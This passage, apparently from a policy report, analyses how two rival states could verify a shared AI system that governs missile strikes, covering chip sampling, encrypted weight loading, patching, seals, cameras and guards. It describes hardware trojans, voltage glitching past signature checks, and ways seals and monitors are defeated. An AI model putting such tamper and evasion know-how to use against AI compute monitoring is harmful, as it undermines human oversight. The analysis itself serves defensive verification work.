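| International body | The body's staff; A's technicians under standing permission | The country where the site stands | A; possibly disloyal staff or the host | High: A depends on the body's speed and on the host | IAEA fuel bank, in operation since 2019 |
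| Each side's hardware on the other's soil | A's staff, if B lets them through; B by force | B | A; B, with unlimited time and equipment | Very high: B could disarm A before attacking | None between rivals; in part the Thor missiles, 1958–1963 |
| Sealed container that A moves | Nobody, until both sides reopen it for inspection | A, though B should see contact break off | A; B might work out the location | Low: A loses the ability to make quick repairs | None |

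## Checking the hardware and loading the disclosed program

Suppose A and B agree on a site in A where inspectors from B live. Before the racks go into service, both sides must be satisfied with the machines and the program loaded onto them, a stage engineers call commissioning. It happens in peacetime and can take months, so B will never have a better chance to look closely. Seals and cameras will later help B detect changes made to the hardware after commissioning, but they can't reveal earlier tampering.

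Pieced together from existing proposals, commissioning would have seven steps:

1. A and B agree on a list of every part, including the software built into it.
2. A delivers more boards than the racks need, and the two sides choose some of them at random.
3. Experts examine those boards in a facility that both sides control, and destroy them in the process.
4. Technicians build the racks from the remaining boards while both sides watch.
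5. They clear the memory and load the disclosed policy.
6. Each side compares the hash of the loaded program with the hash that B accepted.
7. They close the enclosure and seal it.

### The parts list and the random draw

The list needs to include firmware, the low-level software that comes with a component, as well as the GPUs themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors besides the circuits that do the AI work. These processors run firmware, and some of them can reach everything in the chip, including its memory. If A's chips are similar, a rack of 72 GPUs holds between 720 and 2,880 of these processors.

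B will also want to know who has handled each board. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled building, to stop chips from disappearing into secret data centres. This is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them. B could use the same record to check whether a board had spent three unexplained weeks in a laboratory in A, but not whether the factory had built the chip honestly.

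Neither side should be able to steer the random choice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol to generate random numbers for a network device, and the same protocol would work here. For a delivery of 200 boards, A picks a number from 1 to 200, attaches a long random string, and gives B a hash of the two together. B then announces its own number from 1 to 200. A reveals its number and the string, and B checks them against the hash. They add the two numbers, subtracting 200 if the total is over 200, and remove the board with that number. Neither side can steer the result because B chooses without knowing A's number, and A can't change its number after hearing B's. If A refuses to reveal its number, the agreement should let B choose the board.

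The inspection has to protect both sides. Warhead inspectors call the checks that let the inspecting side trust the equipment "authentication" and the host's own checks "certification". *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification gives the host a prime opportunity to tamper, because the host may have intrusive access to the equipment with no inspector present. A and B could avoid this by using a facility where each has its own door guards and cameras, and where nobody is ever alone with a part that will go into a rack. B can take home its share of the boards chosen for destruction and inspect them with methods it would prefer not to show A, because those boards never come back. All of this should happen before A loads anything secret onto the boards.

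### What a laboratory can find in a chip

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. In the destructive method, technicians photograph each layer with a scanning microscope, then strip it off to expose the next. Harack and colleagues aren't sure that even this would work for a complete modern chip.

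Gentler inspection methods find less. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), X-rays can reveal some physical irregularities and faults in the packaging, and ordinary functional tests give little protection against changes that leave the chip's normal behaviour intact. For example, a hidden circuit might do nothing until it receives one particular 128-bit number, and trying every possible number at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

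Microscopy may also miss some alterations. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes research in which attackers changed only the trace impurities that give a transistor its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, and the alteration was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

B also needs the chip's correct layout to compare its pictures with. That layout is among the most valuable secrets of the company that designed the chip, and Harack and colleagues expect firms and their governments to resist showing it to a rival. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neutral authorities could help with this, but concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

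Taking a chip apart destroys it, so B's laboratory has to inspect a different chip from the one in the rack, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. A design flaw would probably be in both if they came from the same production run. But someone could have replaced the silicon inside a single package after an honest factory finished it, and no number of clean samples would rule that out.

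### Why destroying twenty boards is not enough

For a worked example, let each board carry one AI chip. The two racks then need 144 boards. A delivers 200, B destroys 20, and 36 remain as spares. If A has altered one board, the chance that it is among the 20 is 20/200, or 10%. If A has altered ten, B misses them all only if every one of the ten falls among the 180 survivors:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

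B therefore has about a 66% chance of catching at least one. Both figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered board. If it recognises one only half the time, the chance of finding the single board drops to 5%.

As with the missile canisters at Votkinsk, sampling works much better against a cheat who has to alter many items. Harack and colleagues point out that one modified piece of hardware can be enough to get inside a protected system. A's program has to combine the three sensor readings somewhere, and one altered board at that point could make it accept any one reading instead of requiring all three. To find a single altered board with 95% probability, B would have to destroy 190 of the 200, leaving ten. For 144 boards to survive a check that strict, A would have to supply 2,880.

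A 10% risk of being noticed would not deter A for long either. With the invented values used earlier (a gain of 100 if war comes, a loss of 20 if B notices), A would expect to gain from altering a board once the chance of war exceeds 2%. A board may also stay in service for years, so A would count the chance of war over that whole period.

Random checks work much better on records than on hardware. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the false share and *k* the number of checks. Checking a record doesn't destroy it, so B can check thousands more next month. B can't do that with boards, but it can at least draw lots for where each one goes. If an altered board is useful to A only in one particular slot of each rack, a random assignment has a 2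 in 200, or 1%, chance of putting it there. Drawing lots is free, but it fails if the hidden function works from any slot.

### Three decades of work on warhead inspection

Nuclear weapons laboratories have long had a similar problem. Radiation from a warhead reveals a good deal about its design, so the owner will not let a foreign inspector see the measurements. The usual solution is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw data and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Both sides have to trust this barrier, because the inspector relies on it for a correct result and the owner relies on it to reveal nothing else.

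Governments have put serious effort into building information barriers. The *BPG Verification Report* (2012) lists a US study in 1996–97, a joint initiative by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, and British work from 2000 to 2011. Britain and Norway began a joint programme in 2007. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an ingenious design in which the owner supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies its firmware. Each side then adds its own device for receiving the result.

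This work produced prototypes and field exercises, but no complex electronic system that both sides had reason to trust. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that trusted versions had "proved difficult to realize". Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed trusting equipment supplied by another party among the key challenges. Cankaya goes further, saying that researchers tried for three decades and "failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs", which are chips built for one fixed task.

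Most of the recent progress has come from using less digital electronics. Some groups proposed computers from the 1980s, whose chips have features large enough to examine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) concludes that this only partly solves the problem, since someone still has to check the stored software. The same paper demonstrates a barrier made from analogue circuits, which have no program to corrupt. The barrier accepted a genuine sample of highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. A cannot run a 72-chip AI system on analogue circuits, but A and B could use similarly simple parts around the rack, wherever both have to trust the same object.

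The better-known successes of nuclear inspection provide little evidence on this question. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems that states have widely used. However, on-site inspections between Washington and Moscow mostly relied on simple measurements, as at Votkinsk, so the two sides rarely had to trust a complicated machine.

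### One chip that both trust, or a separate one for each

In response to the failure of chip inspection, the reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) propose building one small chip that everybody can trust, while Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build one.

In the FlexHEG design, a "guarantee processor" shares the tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. In its strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, so nobody needs to trust the AI chip itself. The small chip is easier to trust because it can be slow, simple and open to public study. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to guard against hidden functions:

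- Publish the design and compare it with physical scans of chips taken at random.
- Use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of very regular structure whose circuits the user sets up after manufacture. Someone who alters it at the factory doesn't know where the important logic will end up.
- Buy three processors from different makers, give all of them the same work, and follow the majority.

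Aarne and Petrie also propose supervising the factory. Its machines could be locked to the approved design until an international representative released them, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the processor design would take 10 to 40 person-years and that the whole development programme would cost 10 to 100 million dollars, which looks modest for a missile force.

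The protection still depends on hardware that a state can attack. Petrie and Aarne think that national governments can probably defeat today's best enclosures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying treaties were the least mature. FlexHEG devices may also permanently disable the AI chip when they detect tampering. A would be foolish to accept this in a computer that controls its missiles, though it makes sense for a company's training cluster.

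Cankaya assumes that no state should trust a chip it did not make and assemble at home, so each side brings its own computer. Both computers receive the same input, and an output is accepted only if both produce it. A hidden function in one side's computer therefore can't change the accepted output unless the other side's computer produces the same change. The two sides share only parts that people can inspect. For example, an optical splitter, which sends the same light down two fibres, can be made of just fused glass cores that an expert can check under a microscope. The shared parts should also be easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without notice and send it to a laboratory.

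Each state needs its own chips for this, and few can make them. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that most chip design companies rely on foreign factories, especially for the most advanced chips. B may have no domestic product that can run A's model. Cankaya proposes dividing the work. B makes a small, simple computer at home and buys ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation. The small computer sends the AI chips the inputs but not the answer A's machine gave, then compares the two answers itself. This prevents a corrupt chip from simply copying the expected answer. But if the bought chips contained the same hidden function as A's, they could make the same error at the same moment, so B should buy them from a different supplier.

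The two camps are fairly close, since three processors from different makers already come near to Cankaya's scheme. They differ mainly over guards. FlexHEG is meant to stay trustworthy in the owner's hands, while Cankaya assumes that people and cameras watch the machines throughout their operation. A and B have already agreed to post guards, and with only two racks they can afford a second set of machines. Separate trust therefore seems the better choice for a fixed site, and they could build it sooner. But nobody from B is present at a sealed container that A hides, so B would have to depend on a jointly trusted enclosure there, however mature the technology is.

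### Loading a model that B must not copy

On loading day, B must confirm that the right weights go into the machine, although it knows only their hash and must not get a chance to read them.

The technicians first check that no other program is already on the hardware. In a method Cankaya describes, they could fill the memory completely with random data, then ask for samples from random places. If another program were occupying some of the space, part of the random data would be missing. For a group of AI servers, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in disks, which is a good reason to leave the disks out if A can manage without them.

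They then load the weights under two layers of encryption. Harack and colleagues suggest sending encrypted files and their keys to an isolated data centre in separate deliveries. A and B could extend this into a witnessed key ceremony:

1. A encrypts the weights with its own key. B encrypts the result again with a second key. Both note the hash of the final file.
2. One courier brings the file, and officers from each side bring the keys.
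3. In front of witnesses and both sides' cameras, each side enters its key into a small loading computer, which removes B's layer and then A's.
4. An optical splitter sends the decrypted weights to the rack and, at the same time, to a hashing device that B has supplied.
5. The hashing device puts out one hash and nothing else. A's own equipment holds back the output until it has confirmed that this is the hash A expected, so the device cannot send out a piece of the weights instead.
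6. B compares the hash with the one it accepted. The witnesses then destroy the hashing device, because it has seen the weights.

A's layer keeps B from reading the file on the way. B's layer makes the loading computer reject any file that B has not handled. It isn't needed for secrecy, since A already has the weights. The splitter prevents A from showing B's device the right weights while sending different ones to the rack. B should also monitor the power supply. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the instant it checks a signature, so that the chip accepts firmware it should have rejected.

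None of this needs to take long. Filling all 20.7 terabytes of the rack's GPU memory through a single 800-gigabit-per-second network card takes about three and a half minutes. Hashing that much data at an assumed one gigabyte a second would take nearly six hours, but the technicians can reduce that to about five minutes by splitting the file into 72 pieces, hashing them in parallel, and then hashing the list of results.

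A power cut would be more awkward, because the rack would lose the weights from its working memory. If it needed B's key to reload them, B could keep A's missiles out of action by not sending anyone with the key. A should insist that an encrypted copy and both keys stay inside the enclosure, so the rack can restart by itself. Anyone who breaks in might then find the keys, which is one reason to use an enclosure that erases them when it is breached.

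### Repairs and the monthly update

Every repair of a failed chip gives someone an excuse to open the rack. At the failure rate assumed for the sealed container, the two racks together would lose about seven chips a year. Petrie and Aarne also prefer spare capacity to reopening an enclosure. Spare capacity is easier to use in a rack like A's, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in a grid where each chip passes data to its neighbours.

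If A's program can run on 64 of a rack's 72 chips, nobody has to open the rack until a ninth chip fails. The chance of that is about 1% in the first year and 27% by the end of the second. A would therefore open each rack perhaps once every two years, instead of three or four times a year. In return, A gives up a ninth of its computing power, which seems worthwhile.

When a rack needs a new board, the replacement should come from the 36 spares, which both sides have guarded since commissioning, and not from a depot in A. Once the rack has been opened, B has to treat everything within reach of the door as suspect. B would like to take the failed board to a laboratory, but A will not want any memory to leave the site. The two sides could destroy the parts that keep data when the power is off and let B take the processor as one more sample to examine.

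The monthly update doesn't require opening the hardware, but it takes more of B's time. The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that B's inspectors are already on site.

| Change | What B has to recheck | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A setting, within a range that B has already approved | The new value and the new hash | Under an hour |
| The written rules | Every changed line, its effect on the rest, and the new hash | Days |
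| The model weights | All earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the new hash | Weeks |
| A failed board | The new board, its firmware, nearby parts and cables; then clearing, loading and sealing | Most of a day |

New weights are the difficult case because B's old test results apply only to the old model, even if A's engineers regard the retrained one as a small improvement. If testing takes three weeks of every month, B needs a permanent team for it. A can at least avoid interruptions by loading the new version into the spare rack and switching over once B has accepted it.

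Some rules from civilian proposals would not suit A. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop its chip from working if the owner failed to install an update, for instance every three months. In a missile system, B could disarm A by withholding approval of an update until the old version expired, so the old version should keep running for as long as A wants it. Many devices also block a return to earlier software versions so that nobody can reinstall a known flaw. A might need to return to one if an update turns out badly, so the two sides should agree beforehand on which old versions remain available.

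### An urgent patch during fighting

Suppose A and B are at war, and A discovers that B has blinded one kind of sensor, so A's AI withholds every strike. A's engineers can correct the fault in an hour, but under the normal procedure they would show the change to B. B has good reason to refuse it, and would learn from the patch that A has noticed the blinded sensors.

Petrie and Aarne describe an approval system in which a device accepts an update once a set number of parties have signed it. If the parties were A, B and a neutral state, and two signatures were required, A could get its patch without B. But B and the neutral state could also impose a program on A. To prevent that, the rule would have to require A's signature and one from either of the others. The neutral state would have about an hour to understand a change to a missile system, and might approve whatever A sent.

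A could instead ask B in peacetime to approve several versions, including one for the loss of a sensor type, and then switch between them without asking again. This probably covers the most likely failures, but it tells B beforehand how A will respond to each of them, and it doesn't help with a fault that nobody foresaw. Petrie and Aarne also warn that if any permanent fallback version has a security flaw, nobody can correct it without the user's cooperation.

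To fix an unforeseen fault, A will probably want the right to load a patch first and explain it later. B would see at once that the hash had changed, so A could not break its promise secretly. But B would not know what had changed, and during a war it might well assume that the launch rule now required a hit from any one kind of sensor instead of all three. Keeping the launch rule in a separate part that A cannot patch alone would help only a little, because A could rewrite the sensor software so that all three kinds always report a hit. B should expect to lose its assurance about the program the first time A uses this right.

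## Detecting later changes with seals, cameras and guards

B knows what is inside the racks when the technicians close them, but it must also be able to tell that nothing has changed during the months when nobody has a reason to open them. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record showing that an item has not changed since somebody last checked it. To maintain such records, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

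### How the IAEA seals and watches nuclear material

A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep them out. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a seal as a device that joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. A returning inspector therefore has to examine the seal, its wire or cable, and the container itself, because someone could have cut a hole in the container and left the seal undamaged.

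Passive seals have no electronics. The traditional one, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over a loop of wire, with unique markings inside both halves. To check it, the inspector looks over the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna for examination. Inspectors can check its replacement on the spot. The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated* describes a device no larger than a coin, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts so that nobody can copy or replace them unnoticed. It works like this:

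1. The inspector attaches the seal by hand, without tools.
2. The inspector enters its location in dedicated software and stores reference photographs.
3. On a later visit, an inspector reads the seal with a handheld device and compares it with the photographs.
4. The device logs where and when each inspector attached or checked the seal, and who it was.

Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that constantly monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and logs every opening and closing. Encryption protects the seal's identity and log, and inspectors can read some of these seals from a distance. The newest model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

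Cameras cover the time between visits. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment manual, the field of view should include the whole area of interest, and pictures should be frequent enough that any item somebody moves appears in at least two, which is enough to show which way it went.

The images need protection too, because the cameras stand in a building that belongs to the inspected party. Each digital image comes with authentication data, so inspectors can confirm that it came from that camera and that nobody has altered it. The IAEA also encrypts its surveillance data, and either receives them over a secure link or has inspectors review them on site. An earlier IAEA glossary, from 2001, describes housings with a coating that shows signs of tampering, such as anodised aluminium, and hinges that nobody can reach while the housing is closed. Barriers at the cable and ventilation openings stop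 anyone from inserting a tool. The equipment also sends regular data on its own condition, so that inspectors notice a fault or interference early enough to act. If someone has compromised a part that a camera's security depends on, the IAEA no longer accepts that camera's images as evidence.

For items that are very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a closed storage cask, the IAEA normally uses two devices on every plausible route by which material could leave. The devices must work independently and share no "common tampering or failure mode". A seal and a camera would qualify, as would two different types of seal, but not two identical seals. The IAEA recently approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

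### When the record breaks

The 2001 glossary sorts the results of seals and cameras into three classes. A result is acceptable if the device worked, its data agree with what the plant's operator declared, and there is no sign of tampering. It is not acceptable if, for example, a seal was broken or the lights went out in front of a camera. A result can also be inconclusive because of a normal activity that the operator announced beforehand. If someone has to break a seal in an emergency, the IAEA expects to be told by the fastest means available.

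A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the IAEA measures the material again to find out. After inspectors lost access to sites in Iran, the IAEA's head said their first task on returning would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

B has no such fallback with A's racks, because fully examining a chip destroys it. If there is a gap in the record, B can't make up for it by examining the same boards more closely and can only ask for new ones.

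New boards are scarce. If one unexplained gap exposed a whole rack of 72 boards, replacing them would use up all 36 guarded spares and still leave half the rack empty. A could run its program on the second rack, but it would have no backup until the two sides had commissioned another delivery, which might take months.

They can limit the damage by dividing each rack into compartments. If every group of eight boards has its own cover and seal, a broken seal casts doubt on eight boards instead of 72, and the spares are enough for four such incidents. Dividing the racks probably matters more than the choice of seal.

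### From a fuel cask to a working computer

A storage cask can stand untouched for years, but a rack in service draws power, gives off heat, exchanges data with the outside, and sometimes breaks down. Power, cooling and data connections need openings in the enclosure, and repairs require unlocking it.

Cooling requires the largest holes in the enclosure. If a rack draws 120 kilowatts (an assumed but not unusual figure for this class of machine) and the cooling water is allowed to warm by 10°C, nearly three litres of water must flow through the rack every second, which requires pipes wide enough to be a security concern. A and B could put the pumps and filters outside the enclosure, where A's technicians can service them freely, and fit grilles inside the pipes where they pass through the wall. The IAEA's protected ventilation openings follow the same principle on a smaller scale.

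The power supply is simpler to enclose, but A must be able to maintain it without touching the boards. B's instruments also need their own power supply, because a power cut that stopped both the racks and the cameras would leave a gap in B's record when B had good reason to suspect tampering. The IAEA's unattended systems have batteries for short outages.

An extra data cable might be hard to spot on A's racks, because they already need fibre for sensor readings and launch permissions. A cask needs no data cables, so any new wire on one would be alarming. The two sides could run every cable to the racks through one transparent panel, seal the connectors on both sides of it, and put a photograph of its correct state beside it. Inspecting the panel would then take a minute.

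Spare capacity in each rack should make repairs rare enough that the compartments can have single-use seals, which break when opened. An active seal would suit the outer door, which people use more often.

B should prefer active seals wherever it can use them, because a passive seal reveals tampering only when somebody checks it. If B's inspectors check once a day, A could have a changed program in place for up to 24 hours before B knew. That delay is tolerable for stored fuel, which takes time to turn into a weapon, but A's missiles could fly within minutes. An active seal on a fibre loop can raise an alarm at once, and B can keep passive seals as a second record that doesn't depend on electronics.

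#### Where to put the cameras

The two-picture rule requires far more pictures in a computer room than in a hall where cranes move fuel casks. If a crane needs 30 minutes to carry a cask across the hall, a picture every 15 minutes is enough to catch it twice, or 96 pictures a day from each camera. A person could push a connector into a socket in five seconds, and catching that twice takes a picture every 2.5 seconds, or 34,560 a day.

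Software can look through all these images when inspectors can't. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image analysis by deep learning, a kind of AI that learns from examples, at seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially reduced the time inspectors spent on review. Review is also easier when nothing normally happens in view. According to the 2011 manual, cameras are most effective in storage areas with little activity that could resemble the removal of material. A and B can create those conditions by moving desks, tools and consoles out of the room, so that any person who appears on camera is worth checking.

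The cameras should cover the door, the front and back of each rack, the cable panel and one another. A will want screens and keyboards kept out of view. Each side probably needs its own cameras, because the two are military rivals. The IAEA shares some equipment with national authorities, under written arrangements that specify how it keeps its conclusions independent, but it isn't a military rival of the states it inspects.

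A laser curtain, a newer device that detects anything entering a defined space, could cover the floor around the racks. The IAEA uses laser curtains as an efficient alternative to sealing each storage cask separately, and at the end of 2024 it had them at five facilities in four states. Someone approaching A's racks would set off the curtain before touching a seal, which would give the guards a few more seconds to respond.

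### How much a seal can prove

Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA's digital cameras, measuring systems and electronic seals had an availability above 99.9%, which the agency calculates as one minus the ratio of system failures to uses. IAEA staff credit the systems with preserving continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where inspectors could not always reach the sites.

But B needs to know how often a skilled attacker would get past the seal unnoticed, and a breakdown rate doesn't measure that. If A's laboratories learned to open a seal and close it without leaving a trace, the seal would go on working and would still count as available every day.

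In a critique published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, however, outside critics complained of a "disturbing tendency to uncritically use" domestic nuclear security equipment in treaty monitoring. One example was the metal cap seal, which American laboratories had developed for domestic use. Laboratory staff said they had modified such seals before the IAEA adopted them, but the critics examined the modified versions and found the changes very minor.

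The origin of a seal's design matters because domestic and treaty seals face different opponents. The owner of a domestic plant wants the seal to work, and the likely intruder is a thief or a dishonest employee with little time and few tools. Under a treaty, the suspect is the owner, which has laboratories, can obtain samples of the seal and controls the building. The criticism applies less to the IAEA's new passive seal, which its own staff designed and which is gradually replacing the metal cap. The IAEA also has its equipment's security formally assessed, sometimes by outside experts, before authorising it for use. But its seals normally protect civilian material, and A would have far more reason to invest in defeating the ones on its missile computer.

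Cankaya (2026) concludes from this that seals, cameras and chips with unique physical fingerprints are useful, but that no verification system should have any of them as its only layer of defence. Full assurance against a very capable attacker, whose abilities the defender doesn't know, is unlikely to be available soon, "if ever". One reason is that A can build a copy of the guarded room, practise there in secret for a year, and use only a method that has worked every time.

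#### Enclosures that sense an attack

A more ambitious idea is to turn the whole enclosure into a sensor. A fine electrical mesh or a long optical fibre in its walls would register any cut, and instruments inside could detect light, movement or a change in air pressure. The designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees rely on enclosures of this kind around individual AI chips.

Nobody seems to have shown that such an enclosure can protect a whole AI server from a state. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems, and noted that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo, an engineering company that tracks progress in the field, grades physical security and audits as "not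 on track".

Lucid, which develops verification equipment, plans to improve on this within 18 months. It will fit its devices to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses its machines for real work. The institute will choose the attacks, including physical tampering, without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. Both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the defences fail. This is a good test design because the company that builds the equipment has no say in how hard the attackers try. However, the test is mainly of claims about where the chips are, what they do and which model they have loaded, so the enclosure is only one part of it. Lucid warns that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

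A and B could run a similar test with much better attackers. Before commissioning, each could give the other's laboratory a few copies of the complete enclosure and a year to try to get in unnoticed. Neither side would reveal its best method, since it might want to use that method later. But each would learn whether its own people can get in unnoticed, and could refuse any enclosure they defeated.

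### Guards from both sides

The IAEA turned to cameras because it would be "prohibitively expensive" to have people watch every site around the clock. In 2024 it worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. A and B have only one room to watch, so cost is a weaker reason for them to use cameras instead of guards.

Keeping two people at A's racks at all times, in three shifts a day, would take B 2,190 working shifts a year. That is about 15% of the 14,302 days the IAEA spent in the field on all its verification work worldwide in 2023. It is a lot of work for one room, but a small effort by the standards of a missile force. Each post must be filled 168 hours a week, so two posts need about ten people, allowing for leave and illness. That is a third of the number allowed at Votkinsk.

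Guards make the seals more effective by denying an attacker the conditions it rehearsed under. If A's specialists need two undisturbed hours to open a compartment and restore its seal, they can practise in a copy of the room, but they will not get those two hours in the real one while B's people are there.

Cankaya's plan for a verified data centre divides the work between constant watching and random inspection. People or instruments constantly monitor these things:

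- who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch
- the cables of the monitoring equipment
- any suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers
- the outer perimeter

The sensors that detect radio signals and sound send the inspecting state only an alarm. Inspectors check the seals, the sensors and the origin of each device at random intervals. Cankaya presents this as a working draft, based partly on conversations with security experts, and calls its account of possible attacks under-developed. The draft still looks sensible as a list of duties for guards.

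The usual rule in such rooms is that nobody enters alone. For A and B, the pair should consist of one person from each side. On the Sinai model, B's guards may accompany A's repair crew but not keep it out. A visit might work as follows:

1. A's technicians announce a visit and say which compartment they need and why.
2. B has five minutes to send someone. If nobody comes, A may enter anyway, and B treats the racks as unverified.
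3. Guards from both sides search everyone who goes in, and record every tool and part.
4. Inside, one guard from each side stays within reach of each technician.
5. Before leaving, the two guards check the seals together, photograph them, compare serial numbers and sign the same log. Each side keeps a copy.

In a fire or a medical emergency, A's people would go straight in and the guards would follow as soon as they could.

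A also needs protection from B's inspectors. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state could insist on teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch each other. B might do the same for its own protection, and rotate its staff so that none becomes too friendly with A's technicians.

The chief weakness of guards is boredom, because they may spend years beside a closed box without anything happening. B could keep them alert with drills, in which someone makes an agreed, harmless attempt to get past them at an unannounced time. Drills are also the only way for B to measure the guards' detection rate, though the measurement will be imprecise. If the guards notice 16 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The rate might also not apply to a real attempt by A, which could look nothing like the drills.

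### Two layers are better than one, but by how much?

Suppose that the seals reveal tampering 80% of the time and the cameras 70% of the time. If their failures are independent, an attempt escapes both with a probability of

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

B would miss 6% of attempts, compared with 20% if it had only the seals. This improvement depends heavily on the seals and cameras failing independently. A power cut might stop the active seals and the cameras together. One computer might collect the alarms from both, so a fault in it would block both sets of alarms. The same tired guard might check the seals and review the pictures, or one firm might have supplied both systems with the same flaw.

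Suppose that in one attempt out of ten, some shared cause of this kind defeats both layers at once, while each layer's overall rate stays at 80% and 70%. In the other nine attempts the seals then fail 11.1% of the time and the cameras 22.2%. The share that B misses is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.222 ≈ 0.12

So one shared weakness that operates a tenth of the time doubles the number of attempts that B misses.

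| How the failures are related | Attempts that B misses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 6% |
| One attempt in ten defeats both layers together | 12% |
| The cameras fail whenever the seals do | 20% |

In the last case, the cameras add nothing. The IAEA's ban on shared tampering and failure modes is meant to prevent this, and A and B could follow it by giving each layer its own batteries, cables, alarm computer and supplier.

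Real attackers make the problem worse because they choose their method and timing. A rate of 80% is an average over many kinds of attempt, and A would use the kind that works best, at a time when, for example, half the cameras are down for maintenance. However, Cankaya points out that a state cheating secretly has to get past every layer at once on every attempt, and a single failure exposes it. This is an advantage for B if A needs to enter repeatedly. With a 6% chance of success each time, three entries would all succeed about twice in 10,000 tries. If A can do everything in one visit, the advantage is much smaller.

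The lower the miss rate, the more a month without alarms can reassure B. In a tense month, B might think there is a 10% chance that A will tamper with the racks. If no alarm goes off that month, B can lower its estimate to about 0.7% with a miss rate of 6%, but only to about 2.2% with a miss rate of 20%. Both estimates are well below 10%, and either might help to calm a nervous government.

Deterrence improves less. With the invented values used earlier, if B detects half of all attempts, A is tempted once the chance of war exceeds 10%. If B detects 94%, that threshold rises to 18.8%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 20%, because the penalty for getting caught stays the same. Past a certain point, B would do better to increase the penalty than to buy more cameras.

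### A false alarm every ten days

More sensors also produce more false alarms. Suppose the racks have 20 sensors, including the active seals, the laser curtain and the instruments in the enclosure, and each gives a false alarm once every 200 days. Together they produce one every 200 ÷ 20 = 10 days, or about 365 over ten years. If A tampers with the racks once in that time and B's sensors detect it, only about one alarm in 366 is genuine.

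Guards who have dealt with a hundred false alarms will respond slowly to the next one. The sensors also should not trigger anything as drastic as erasing the program, because doing so at every alarm would disarm A about three times a month.

One remedy is to act only when two sensors go off together. If the false alarms are independent, two of the 20 would sound within a minute of each other about once in 400 years. But this also discards genuine warnings. In the example with the seals and cameras, B would notice tampering only if *both* detected it, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, instead of 94%. In practice, false alarms are also rarely independent, because a passing lorry or a dip in the power supply might set off five sensors at once.

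The two sides could combine the rules. A single alarm would send the guards to inspect the rack. Two alarms of different kinds within a minute would start the full procedure. Erasing the keys that A keeps in the enclosure for restarting the program should require even stronger evidence, such as a cut in the wall mesh together with light inside. Even then, the program already in working memory should keep running.

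A and B should also measure the false alarms before they rely on the sensors. The IAEA tests its unattended systems at headquarters for at least 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits when the manual appeared. At one false alarm every ten days, a 90-day test of A's racks would produce about nine. That is enough to identify the common causes but too few to estimate the rate reliably, so a year-long test would be better.

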